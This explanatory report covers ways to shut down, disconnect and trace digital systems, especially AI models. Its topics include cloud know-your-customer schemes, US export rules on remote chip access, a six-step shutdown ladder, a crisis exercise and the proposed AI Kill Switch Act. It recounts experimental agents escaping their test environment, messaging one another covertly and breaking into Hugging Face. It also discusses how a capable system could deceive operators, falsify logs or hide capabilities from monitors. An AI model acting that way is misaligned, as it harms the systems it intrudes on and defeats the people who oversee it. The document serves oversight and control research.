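# Switching off, disconnecting and tracing digital systems as means of governing them

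## What a digital system needs in order to run

A digital system, such as a website, a payment network or an AI model, is software running on physical machines. The machines need electricity, and most also need a network connection because the system's users are elsewhere. Running them also creates records, from log files to electricity bills. Governments and companies can use these needs and records to find and stop a system they judge dangerous. Authorities have long done this with criminal websites. Whether it works on AI systems is a newer question, and the answer depends on how the system runs and what counts as stopping it.

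A *lever* here is a point at which an outside party can stop, limit or observe a digital system. A *kill switch* is any arrangement made in advance for stopping a system quickly, whether it acts on the software, the network or the power supply. Large AI systems run across many computers at once, so they have no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out.

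### One request, there and back

*A Day in the Life of a Prompt*, a white paper from the network-equipment maker Cisco, describes what happens when someone types a question into a chatbot. The app bundles the question with the earlier conversation, hidden instructions and an access key that identifies the account. It looks up the AI provider's network address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and opens an encrypted connection. The bundle then travels through the user's internet provider and the long-distance lines beyond it.

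The user's request reaches a gateway, a server placed in front of the model, which checks the access key, enforces usage limits and logs the request. Routing software then picks a model, a region and a group of machines for the job. Inside the data centre, an ordinary processor cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number), and a scheduler holds the request for a moment so that the expensive AI chips can handle several users' requests together. The chips process the whole question, then produce the answer one token at a time, and each token goes back to the user as soon as it is produced. If a model is too large for one chip, many chips share the calculation over a network inside the data centre that is separate from, and much faster than, the one carrying users' requests.

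Distance adds little to the time a user waits for an AI model's answer. In Cisco's worked example, the first piece of the answer takes about 350 milliseconds to arrive, only 40 of which are spent travelling over the network. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words. A data centre can therefore serve people who live under another country's laws, and a government that can give orders to the user's internet provider may have no authority over the data centre.

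Those machines use a great deal of power in a small space. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, or about as much as a microwave oven. A standard cabinet of 72 such chips draws over 100 kilowatts, ten times as much as a typical cabinet in an ordinary data centre. The chips' heat must be removed, and cooling uses from 7% to more than 30% of a data centre's electricity, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The electricity comes from the public grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, with batteries and backup generators for outages.

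| Stage | What it depends on | What it records | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | Electricity, an account, a connection | The conversation, the app's history | The user |
| Internet provider and long-distance lines | Electricity, cables, routers, a DNS entry | Which address the device contacted, when, and how much data passed | The internet provider |
| Gateway | Electricity, a reachable network address | Log-ins, times, amount of use | The AI provider or its cloud company |
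| Model servers | Electricity, AI chips, a copy of the model, the internal network | Stored conversations, how hard each machine is working | The AI provider or its cloud company |
| Building | Grid or on-site generation, cooling | Meter readings, fuel and chip purchases, cooling equipment visible from above | The utility, suppliers, anyone with satellite images |

Every stage uses electricity, nearly every stage uses a connection, and every stage leaves something behind. The three main levers for governing digital systems are therefore *power*, *connectivity* and *data traces*. A data trace is any record or physical sign that a system leaves.

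An authority can use traces to identify which company, building or account to act on, but traces alone do not stop a system. Some reveal much more than others. An internet provider can see that a customer contacted a chatbot, but encryption hides the words. The chatbot's provider can read everything. ChatGPT, as Lockwood notes in *LLM inferencing*, keeps conversations, prompts and the data about them in a cloud database. Power use is noticeable only when many requests are added together. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the energy needed to answer a 100-word message to a free chatbot at 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. The large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, and the upper figure is enough to power a mid-sized city.

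### Models, chips and the companies that rent them out

The chips run a trained model, which is in essence a file of numbers called *weights*. NTIA's *Glossary*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. The larger version of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The smaller version is a 166.9-gigabyte download, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4 Flash Hardware Requirements* (2026). That fits on a cheap portable drive, but running the model takes a far more powerful computer than most people have at home. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model. DeepSeek lets anyone download its weights, which makes DeepSeek-V4 an *open-weight model*. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their strongest models.

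*Training* produces the weights by passing huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting the numbers as it goes. Its size is usually measured in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.) Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 FLOP for a recent training run at the frontier, on hundreds of thousands of chips. *Serving*, which engineers also call inference, runs the finished model for users and takes about 10^14 FLOP per reply, so that training run took about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

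Training is a large, one-off event that needs one or more very big sites, whereas a single served copy of the finished model can run on a small part of such a site. A popular service, however, runs a great many copies. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for serving models and half for research and training.

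Lawmakers also use FLOP. Under European Commission guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as "general-purpose", and so falls under EU obligations, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of a current frontier run. Such a threshold is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes outdated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that regulators can use computing power to see who is building what, steer resources and enforce prohibitions. It also warned that this approach would become less effective as hardware and software improve, because any given capability needs less hardware over time. On the hardware side, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023.

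Developers often do not own the machines their models run on. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from *cloud providers*, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle that let customers use computers in their data centres for a fee. An authority that wants to stop a model may therefore turn to the developer, which controls the software, or to the cloud provider, which controls the data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes giving cloud providers a formal role in regulation. They would protect valuable property such as weights from theft, keep records, check what their customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. Further up the supply chain, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. A supplier or component that a system cannot easily replace is called a *chokepoint*, because whoever controls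 it can control the system.

### Four ways of running a system

Most people only ever use *hosted systems*, such as ChatGPT. A hosted system runs on machines that its provider controls or rents, and users reach it over the internet. Switching off, disconnecting and tracing all apply to it, because a known company runs it in known buildings and its users need a connection.

A *distributed system* runs in many places under one controller, while a *decentralised system* runs on machines with many owners and has no single controller. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, ask policymakers to distinguish them. Their example of a distributed system is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres. Their decentralised example is INTELLECT-1, a model that many contributors trained together, using chips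 on different continents and ordinary internet connections.

The two would look much alike on a map, but they would be very different for an official with an order to deliver. OpenAI can halt the work at every site with one decision, whereas a network that truly had no coordinator would offer, in the words of Kryś and colleagues, "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They also report that, as of mid-2025, every existing training scheme still had some central element, either a server that merged the results or an organisation that handed out the work. Their definitions concern training, but the question of how many controllers there are also applies to serving, which developers are working to decentralise too.

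An *air-gapped system* runs on machines with no connection to outside networks. For example, a laboratory could download DeepSeek-V4 and copy it onto servers in a locked room, with no network connection outside that room. Cutting off internet access would not stop the system, and internet providers would have no traffic from it to observe. The servers would still need power, and someone would have had to buy their chips.

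The categories overlap. A large hosted service is nearly always distributed too, since its provider runs it from several data centres, and different people can be running the same open-weight model in each of the four ways at the same time.

### What "stopped" can mean

An official who announces that a system has stopped may mean any of three things, and they are far apart in difficulty.

*Stopping a running copy* ends the program on particular machines. Either a command from the operator or cutting the power to the building will do this. The weights stay on the disks. Users of a large service may not notice, because the routing software that Cisco describes can send requests to another model or provider when the first one fails. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that software engineers regard a "single point of failure" as a devastating design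 fault and plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of the machines.

*Stopping all copies* means ending the program everywhere it runs. The essay distinguishes the difficulty of locating every copy from that of reaching each one. The provider of a hosted system should have an inventory of its own machines, which it can use to locate every copy, but nobody has an inventory of the machines running an open-weight model.

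*Preventing a restart* means ensuring that nobody who wants to run the system again has both the weights and the chips to do it. Restarting a system is cheap compared with building it, because the developer has already paid for the training. The owner of a closed model could delete every copy of the weights, unless someone had stolen one. DeepSeek cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded, so preventing a restart of its models would depend on keeping chips from anyone who wants to run them. Authorities do not always want to rule out a restart. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a developer to preserve the weights after an emergency shutdown, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The shutdown would stop the copies that the company runs but leave it technically able to restart them.

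### Why the question became urgent in 2026

All this mattered less when AI systems only answered questions, because a chatbot does nothing until it receives a request. An *AI agent*, a model that carries out tasks on its own, can run code, make payments and operate other systems. It can also start programs on machines its provider does not control, and those programs may keep running after the provider stops the model.

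In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same week, as Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) recounts. Two more US bills on controlling AI followed in September, when Axios reported that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point pointed out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI now runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that anyone who wanted to shut all of it down would first have to find it.

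## Finding a system by the traces it leaves

An authority may start with a harm, such as a break-in, and look for the machines that caused it, or start with known machines, such as those in a new data centre, and try to find out what they are running. Logs and account records help most in the first case, while chip sales, electricity use and satellite pictures help most in the second.

| Trace | Who holds it | What it can prove | How soon it is available | How it can mislead |
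|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | Cloud provider, AI provider, bank | Who pays, for how many chips and hours | At once to the provider; to an authority, after a request or order | The payer may be a reseller, a shell company or a thief using someone else's account |
| Usage logs | Whoever runs the machine, and the owner of any machine it contacted | What a program did, and when | Within seconds, if someone is watching | A harmless test and a real attack can look alike |
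| Network traffic | Internet providers, data-centre operators | That two addresses exchanged data, and how much | Live to the operator; afterwards only if the operator kept records | Many customers may share an address, or traffic may pass through a third party |
| Chip sales and shipments | Chipmakers, server makers, customs offices | The most computing power a buyer could have | Weeks or months after the sale | The buyer may resell the chips or rent them out |
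| Power draw | Utility, grid operator, site operator | That a site is running, and how hard | Live to the utility, which learns of a planned large site long before it opens | Other heavy computing looks much the same |
| Satellite images | Imaging companies, governments | That a large site exists, and how much cooling it has | Within days, often while builders are still at work | A picture shows neither the tenant nor the software |

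### Accounts, payments and identity checks

Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so a customer's bill is also a rough measure of the computing they used. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of capacity, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A provider can therefore estimate how large a customer's project has grown without looking at the customer's programs or data.

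Egan and Heim (2023) built a proposal on this fact in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowing from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who their clients are. A cloud provider would keep a running total of each customer's computing. Before the total reached a set threshold, the customer would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors and the identities of its *beneficial owners*, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these against government registers, ask what the computing was for, and watch for later changes. It would also report to the US government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as a company on a sanctions list, one with unclear funding, or one asking for far more computing than the leading models need.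 Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which in 2023 would have covered only a handful of projects.

The customer might even be an AI model. Egan and Heim mention that a model could behave like a computer worm and acquire more computing power for itself. A provider that dealt only with real legal entities would make this harder, and would have somebody to contact if something went wrong.

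Verifying what a customer is doing is much harder than verifying who the customer is. Training and large-scale serving both keep many chips busy, and some providers sell "confidential" computing that prevents even the provider from seeing the customer's data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers using signals such as power and network use have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if training runs are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 large computing jobs are AI training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it will catch nine or ten of the training runs and raise about 50 false alarms. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who deliberately disguise their work.

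Banking also shows that reporting rules can be ignored or evaded. According to Egan and Heim, US banks mostly neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some bank customers responded by splitting transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. AI developers could likewise split a training run across providers, and US antitrust law may limit how far competing providers can share the information that would expose this.

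The United States has no general requirement for such identity checks. An executive order of October 2023 called for checks on foreign customers, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department had meanwhile proposed a detailed rule, which AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). Since January 2026, however, export rules have required exporters seeking case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to certify identity checks and safeguards on remote access (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

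### Usage logs and the break-in at Hugging Face

An account record identifies a customer, and a log records what the customer's software did. The logs from the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, contained warnings weeks before anyone understood them.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents found ways to get online and to leave one another messages on a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw signs of both in late May. The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. The dates below come from that account, OpenAI's longer technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

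| Date in 2026 | What the companies noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
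| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's security monitoring connected several suspicious signals | Hugging Face removed the intruder and disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual account activity in its own systems | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence held by the two companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
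| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

The agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected them quickly, using a language model to sort real threats from the everyday noise in its security data. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial AI models had refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines.

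None of this told Hugging Face whose agents they were, and on 16 July, when it disclosed the breach, it said it still did not know which model had powered them. The next day OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI connected the agents to the breach only on 20 July, after a separate alert, when its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. Identifying the source took nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face's production systems, and 23 days from the alert of 27 June.

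Finding the remaining copies took longer still. By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July they shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI had full legal and technical access to its own machines but still missed this version for several days.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and some even remarked that their actions were probably unauthorised. But OpenAI is judging its own system on an incident whose details it already knew. An earlier alert would also have helped only if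 somebody had acted on it, and the people who investigated the alert of 27 June let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, which addresses this problem, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What outsiders can see on the network

The server name in Hugging Face's records was a network trace, and it was useful because investigators could connect it to a known incident. Without such an incident, network traffic is hard to interpret, because encryption leaves only addresses, times and volumes visible. A thousand-word chatbot answer is about six kilobytes of text, less than a small photograph, so a model serving a few users does not stand out by volume. Training at a single site can send even less traffic outside, because the chips exchange their results over the data centre's internal network.

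Traffic is better as supporting evidence. Egan and Heim list connections from a country of concern, and large data transfers to or from one, as possible warning signs. A download of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 would show up as a 167-gigabyte transfer, but so would a download of a large video game. If nobody recorded the transfer at the time, an investigator cannot recover the record later.

### Chip sales and the rule on renting chips

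Sales and customs records give an upper limit on what a company could be doing with its own hardware, but they don't show when chips change users without moving. For several years this was the main gap in American export controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

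Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies built data centres there to supply computing power to China. Trade figures would have correctly placed the chips in South-East Asia, but would not have shown that users in China were relying on them.

In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, and this applied wherever those companies were located. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced chips subject to US export law, and it works as follows:

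- **Who the customer is.** The rule applies to computing power supplied to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country on a US list that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- **How much computing.** A licence becomes necessary when such a company can use more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
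- **What the supplier knows.** The duty to get a licence applies to a supplier that knows of the intended use. As Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out, being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge.
- **What happens after delivery.** A data centre that later starts renting installed chips to such a company needs permission too. Operators already doing so above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

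The rule also creates a new trace, which should exist before an investigation begins. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects chip suppliers to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

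No one yet knows how well this works, and its legal basis may be open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to do this. The records depend on honest answers about ownership, and a company using chips from outside the reach of US law would not appear in them. Location checks built into chips could one day show where the chips are, but not who is renting them.

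Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Officials could then check one figure against the other. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, for example, 10,000 chips should draw about 14 megawatts, so the operator of a site that declared 10,000 chips but drew 40 megawatts would need to explain the difference.

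### Power, satellite pictures and the size of a training run

Whether outsiders can detect an AI system from its electricity use depends mainly on whether the system is being trained or run for users. For example, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP might last 100 days and use chips that each achieve 40% of their peak speed of 10^15 operations per second.

1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
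2. Each chip delivers 40% of 10^15, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 145,000 chips.
4. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, the site draws about 200 megawatts.

The inputs are reasonable for an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The US rule's performance units multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. If 12 million units equal 750 chips, each chip accounts for 16,000 units, or 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits per operation. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. Adding about a tenth for cooling gives roughly 11 kilowatts, or 1.4 per chip. The 40% utilization is within the range of 38% to 43% that Meta achieved when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same run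 on current hardware would need fewer chips and less power. Chips that were twice as fast but drew the same power would halve both figures.

The largest current runs are harder to estimate because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish compute totals for their strongest models. Ostrovsky's figure of about 10^26 FLOP, on hundreds of thousands of chips, is probably low. On the assumptions above, 200,000 chips would finish such a run in about two weeks. A 1,000-megawatt site, the largest size for which Epoch AI tracks more than a few examples, could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The largest runs therefore probably use between 10^26 and a few times 10^27 FLOP, so the example is a realistic frontier run.

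A single served copy is on an entirely different scale.

| Use | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
| Computing power at the US remote-access limit | 750 | 1 megawatt |
| One server running a copy of a finished model | 8 | 11 kilowatts |

A data centre that draws 200 megawatts, a fifth of what a mid-sized city uses, needs a grid connection or its own power station, along with rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI uses these photographs and building permits to estimate the capacity of large AI sites. Ansari notes that infrared images can also reveal a data centre by its heat, even if its owner has not declared it.

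A server that draws eleven kilowatts uses about as much power as an electric car on a home charger in Europe. It fits in an ordinary office building and would not stand out on the electricity bill. Its eight chips could still produce more than a quarter of a million replies a day, at 10^14 FLOP per reply and only a tenth of the efficiency assumed for training.

So outsiders can see frontier training but often cannot see serving, although popular services such as ChatGPT are visible. Smaller training runs can also go unseen. BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, too little to reveal a site to outsiders. The remote-access limit is also well below the frontier. On the same assumptions, 750 chips would complete about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, around half a percent of the example run. They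 could also fill more than 90 eight-chip servers, each running its own copy of a finished model.

Even at a very large site, electricity use shows that the computers are under heavy load but not whether they are training an AI model. Climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power, and a developer can switch the same chips from training a model to running it for users. Ansari found no published study of how often detecting training from power use would raise false alarms, and argues that regulators need one before they rely on this method. The EU, the United States and the UK currently have no independent technical means of confirming how much computing a developer used, and rely on what developers report.

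### The privacy objection

Nearly all the companies and people in these records will have done nothing wrong. A cloud provider's files can reveal a company's research plans, and an AI provider's logs can contain its users' medical questions or legal problems. Collecting such records in one place makes them more attractive to thieves, and a government may later use them for purposes unrelated to dangerous AI. Egan and Heim expected industry to strongly resist any scheme that significantly affected privacy, citing Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone.

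They reply that their scheme would not need a customer's code or data. The provider already knows how many chips the customer has rented, for how long, and how they are connected, because it needs these facts to fill the order and send the bill. A high threshold would also exempt most customers.

This addresses the concern about what customers are computing better than the concern about who they are. Egan and Heim list possible requirements that include the home addresses, dates of birth, nationalities and identity numbers of owners and key staff. These requirements would also let a provider count a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern" towards a high-risk profile, which could put people under suspicion because of where they work.

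Lawmakers might not keep the scheme narrow, either. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered services that deliver web pages, relay traffic and look up internet addresses, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Those services handle a great deal of activity unrelated to AI training.

The conflict is sharper for the contents of logs. OpenAI's new monitoring is promising because it reads what its models write. This exposed no customers in the July tests because the models were working on OpenAI's own tasks. Using the same method on a public chatbot would require software, and sometimes staff, to read private conversations. Providers can already do this, but that does not settle when they should, or when they should give the results to a government.

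The Hugging Face case suggests that investigators can share much less than a full log. The two companies established the connection by comparing a few credentials, a server name and an outside account. Hugging Face also analysed the log on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials from other companies. In future, companies could likewise exchange a few identifiers first and ask for fuller records only after a match.

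How long to keep records is a harder question. OpenAI's investigators traced the agents' first known file on the affected service to 20 April, three months before the company connected its models to the break-in. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the earliest evidence. One compromise is to keep, for many months, records of which account used which machine, and to delete the contents of customers' conversations much sooner. Software could still check conversations as they happen, but investigators who discovered a problem three months later would know who had used the system and not what they had asked it to do.

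## Choosing what to shut off and who may order it

An official who has traced a dangerous system to a company or a building still has to choose an action and find someone with the authority to order it. Often only a private company can take the least damaging action, and it may have no legal duty to do so.

Kill switches are ordinary equipment in heavy industry. At refineries and chemical plants, safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions, and the engineers who design them know in advance which valve has to close. An AI incident could start in many different places. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore list questions that a shutdown order may have to answer:

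1. Where is the incident coming from?
2. Which action, or combination of actions, would stop it with the least disruption?
3. Who controls that action, and how can officials reach them?
4. How will anyone check that it worked?

Nearly every method has a narrow and a broad version. A network company can block one address or thousands, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. If a criminal is misusing a commercial chatbot, blocking the criminal's account or address may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may call for several broader actions at once, which disrupt more bystanders and require more people to cooperate.

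### Six steps, from monitoring to the grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists the options in order of escalation, from watching the system to disconnecting it from the electricity grid. Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most costly option.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
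| 1 | Detect and monitor the system's activity | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily, or cancel its credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) | Developer, cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
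| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force a disconnection from the network | Long-distance carriers, internet exchanges, the operator of a shared data centre | Many private companies have to act, a single missed connection can spoil the attempt, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
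| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses machines abroad |

Colgan and colleagues designed the ladder for *loss of control*, when people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. They separate this from human misuse and ordinary breakdowns because in those cases a government can order an owner to act.

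Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the early steps might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it. Or the people involved may not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures are not independent, because a capable system could deceive its operators, falsify its logs and persuade people to wait. If the failures were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, all four would happen together once in 10,000 emergencies. Because they are linked, the real chance of all four could be far closer to one in ten than to one in 10,000.

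The steps run only roughly from least to most disruptive. Shutting down a model that a billion people use (step 3) would affect far more people than switching off one customer's servers in a shared data centre (step 4). Working through the steps strictly in order could also waste hours. While waiting for the developer to answer, an official can look up the data-centre operator's emergency number.

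### How a crisis exercise turned on blame

Officials may also have to choose before they know who is responsible. The research organisation RAND began running an exercise on this problem in spring 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the first four runs. In each two-hour run, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

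In the first half, a cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players did not know who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

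The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruled out the response it needed a week later.

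The players therefore looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups questioned whether the United States could shut systems down on a large scale. They had no list of what to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. Their ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

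This is much stronger evidence about what people ask for in a crisis than about what a government would do. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, mostly from RAND or other research organisations. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of officials. Smith and colleagues drew their findings from notes on the discussions and did not test whether any of the proposed actions would work.

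The Hugging Face break-in supports part of the finding, since identifying the source took nine days, two more than the week between the two halves of the exercise. But a victim can usually remove an intruder and cancel stolen credentials without knowing who the intruder is, as Hugging Face did. Knowing the source matters much more to an authority that wants to shut down somebody else's machines, especially if they are in another country.

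### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

No US law was written for this purpose, but several bills would change that. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would require certain AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

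The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the chips in the earlier training example. That is a little less than a recent frontier run used.

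A threshold in dollars becomes outdated too. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $67 million in a year, and the law would not cover a company that trained an equally capable model then. Homeland Security could correct for this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring gentler options, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue the requirements but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies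 might have to build these controls before the standards came out.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
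- The system concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out, and according to Anadolu Agency, the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would then confirm compliance, and Homeland Security would verify this through audits, operating data or on-site inspections. This clearly answers CSET's question about checking, at least for machines the company controls.

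A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

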